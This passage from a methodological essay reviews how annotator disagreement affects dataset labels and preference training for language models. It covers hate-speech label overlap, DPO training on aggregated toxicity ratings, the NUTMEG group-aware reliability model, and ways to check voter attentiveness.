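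For each pair of workers on these 405 posts, they measured the overlap in highlighted words by dividing the number both had marked by the number at least one had marked. Among pairs who chose different labels, the overlap was at least 0.3 for 73.1% and above 0.5 for 58.2%. The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one. Some pairs highlighted identical words but gave opposite labels.

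Workers who misread a post would probably highlight different words, so the overlap makes misreading an unlikely explanation for most of these disputes. It does not rule out indifference, because someone who spots the obvious slur and then picks either label without much thought would produce the same data as someone with a firm view of where hatred begins. Muhumuza and colleagues concede that they cannot separate real differences in threshold from noise with three workers per post.

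They also trained three versions of a classifier, using the majority label, the proportions of the three labels, or a separate output for each of 106 workers. All three scored between 80% and 83% on posts with unanimous labels and between 55% and 58% on disputed ones. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change in training can repair the labels and that the remedy must come earlier, for example from a graduated scale of harm. The low scores are to be expected, since accuracy requires a single correct label and the workers did not agree on one. The classifiers differed more usefully in their confidence when they got a hate-or-offensive dispute wrong. It averaged 71% with majority labels and just under 50% with separate outputs, which better reflects the disagreement.

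### Training models on disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested how discarding dissenting ratings affects a language model. In their study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany used five-point scales to rate answers to prompts about gender. Each of the 1,761 answers had about three raters, and the raters disagreed on 85% of them. Ali and colleagues combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used them to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with DPO. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers, and its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time.

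| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating per answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater per answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Training on every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than training on the majority vote. Part of the advantage may come from having more data, since the full set has 5,475 ratings, while one label per answer gives at most 1,761, and only about 260 answers had unanimous ratings. But training on each answer's average rating, which also gives one label per answer, did nearly as well as training on the full set. This suggests that dissenting ratings carry information that a majority vote discards.

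The result does not show that models must preserve disagreement to benefit, because an average also merges the raters' views into one number. The outcome is also a single quantity, where lower is better, and it does not measure whether people with minority views would like the resulting model.

The choice of raters made a smaller difference. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, while models trained on every rating differed by 0.084 from models trained on the majority's. A filter that removed more women than men would therefore shift the model, but by less than switching between those two ways of combining ratings.

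### Separating error from dissent by group

If the analyst knows which group each person belongs to, one model can allow for both careless raters and groups that disagree. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, start from MACE, which assumes one true label per item, and give each group its own. Let T be the label that group k considers right for an item, θ_j the probability that rater j of that group is trying, and ξ_j the pattern of answers that rater j gives when not trying. The model is then

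P(rater j gives label a) = θ_j · [1 if a = T, otherwise 0] + (1 − θ_j) · ξ_j(a)

A minority rater who often contradicts the majority can still have a high θ_j, as long as other minority raters give the same answers.

Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 150 raters, 80% of them in a majority group, and 500 items with five labels each. They varied the share of items on which the groups truly disagreed from none to all, and the average spam rate from 0 to 25%. NUTMEG's estimates of raters' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. MACE and the other standard methods recovered the majority's labels well but increasingly failed to recover the minority's as the groups' disagreement grew.

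Estimating the views of a small group takes many more labels. When the minority made up 30% of raters, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on its views, but at 10% even 15 labels were not enough. With five random raters per item, a 10% minority has no rater on 59% of the items, compared with 17% for a 30% minority. Deliberately assigning raters from the small group costs less than collecting more labels from everyone.

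On real ratings, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's opinions about politeness better than classifiers trained on majority, MACE or unfiltered labels. There was no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues suggest that opinions about offensiveness varied more from person to person than between demographic groups. NUTMEG can't represent that kind of variation because it assumes that everyone in a group agrees when they try, so it still treats a sincere dissenter within a group as a spammer.

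NUTMEG handles labels, but its approach would also work for votes if each group had its own Bradley–Terry scores and each voter had a reliability parameter. The upside-down solution that affects worker reliability models could then arise separately in every group, so the analyst would need trusted voters or test questions in each one.

### What else a site can collect

Repeating a question tests a voter without comparing them to anyone else. In the example with A and B, a voter from either group gives the same answer twice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, and a guesser does so 50% of the time. If a site repeats 20 such pairs and requires 14 matching answers, about 6% of guessers pass and 5% of sincere voters fail, whichever group they belong to. But a voter who prefers an item only 60% of the time repeats their answer 52% of the time and looks like a guesser. The test therefore works only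 on pairs where the voter has a strong preference, and a saboteur who votes consistently also passes it.

Test questions with known answers are useful when everyone can see the answer, such as which of two texts is longer. Sites should use them only to check whether voters are paying attention. If a site instead builds them from pairs on which most workers agreed, as Chen and colleagues suggest, a voter with a sincere minority view on those pairs will fail.

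Voters' written reasons reveal some misunderstandings, such as when a voter praises the answer they rejected. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank note that such explanations put disagreement in context but do not fully distinguish variation from error. Voters can also invent a reason for a careless choice.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents Community Alignment, one of the few public datasets that offer several of these checks together. It has 233,319 comparisons from five countries, with many per annotator, at least ten annotators on each of over 2,500 sets of answers, and written reasons for 44% of the annotations. The dataset also addresses a problem that arises before anyone votes. If all the answers reflect one outlook, people with another outlook have nothing to vote for, and no treatment of the votes can recover their preference. When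 21 language models answered everyday questions in English, their answers matched the values of only 41% of the people surveyed. Asking one model to write four answers with diverse values gave people a wider choice than sampling answers from all 21 models.

### Choices that remain

Suppose a site has established that the 20 voters who favour B are attentive, consistent and sincere. Several score gaps are still defensible because they answer different questions. The pooled gap of 1.05 predicts what a random visitor will choose. The average of the two groups' gaps, 0.8 × 2.2 − 0.2 × 2.2 = 1.3, takes account of how strongly each group feels, if the scores are accepted as a measure of that. Two separate rankings would suit both groups, but the site would need to know which group each visitor belongs to. Someone also has to decide whose opinions the votes should represent, since a group that makes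 up 20% of a site's voters may make up 5% or 40% of the people who use the models.

A developer may also decide not to follow a sincere preference. One disputed prompt in MultiPref asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer listed some, and the other said that physical discipline is not acceptable. A developer can reasonably train a model to give the second answer whatever share of annotators prefer the first, but that policy needs a defence on its merits. If a trimming rule removes the votes for the first answer as outliers, the developer can adopt the policy without defending it or even noticing it.

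Where only one answer is possible, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank point to courts, which issue a single binding ruling by majority and publish the dissenting opinions with it. The maintainers of a leaderboard or dataset could similarly release the votes they discard, along with the rule they used to discard them.
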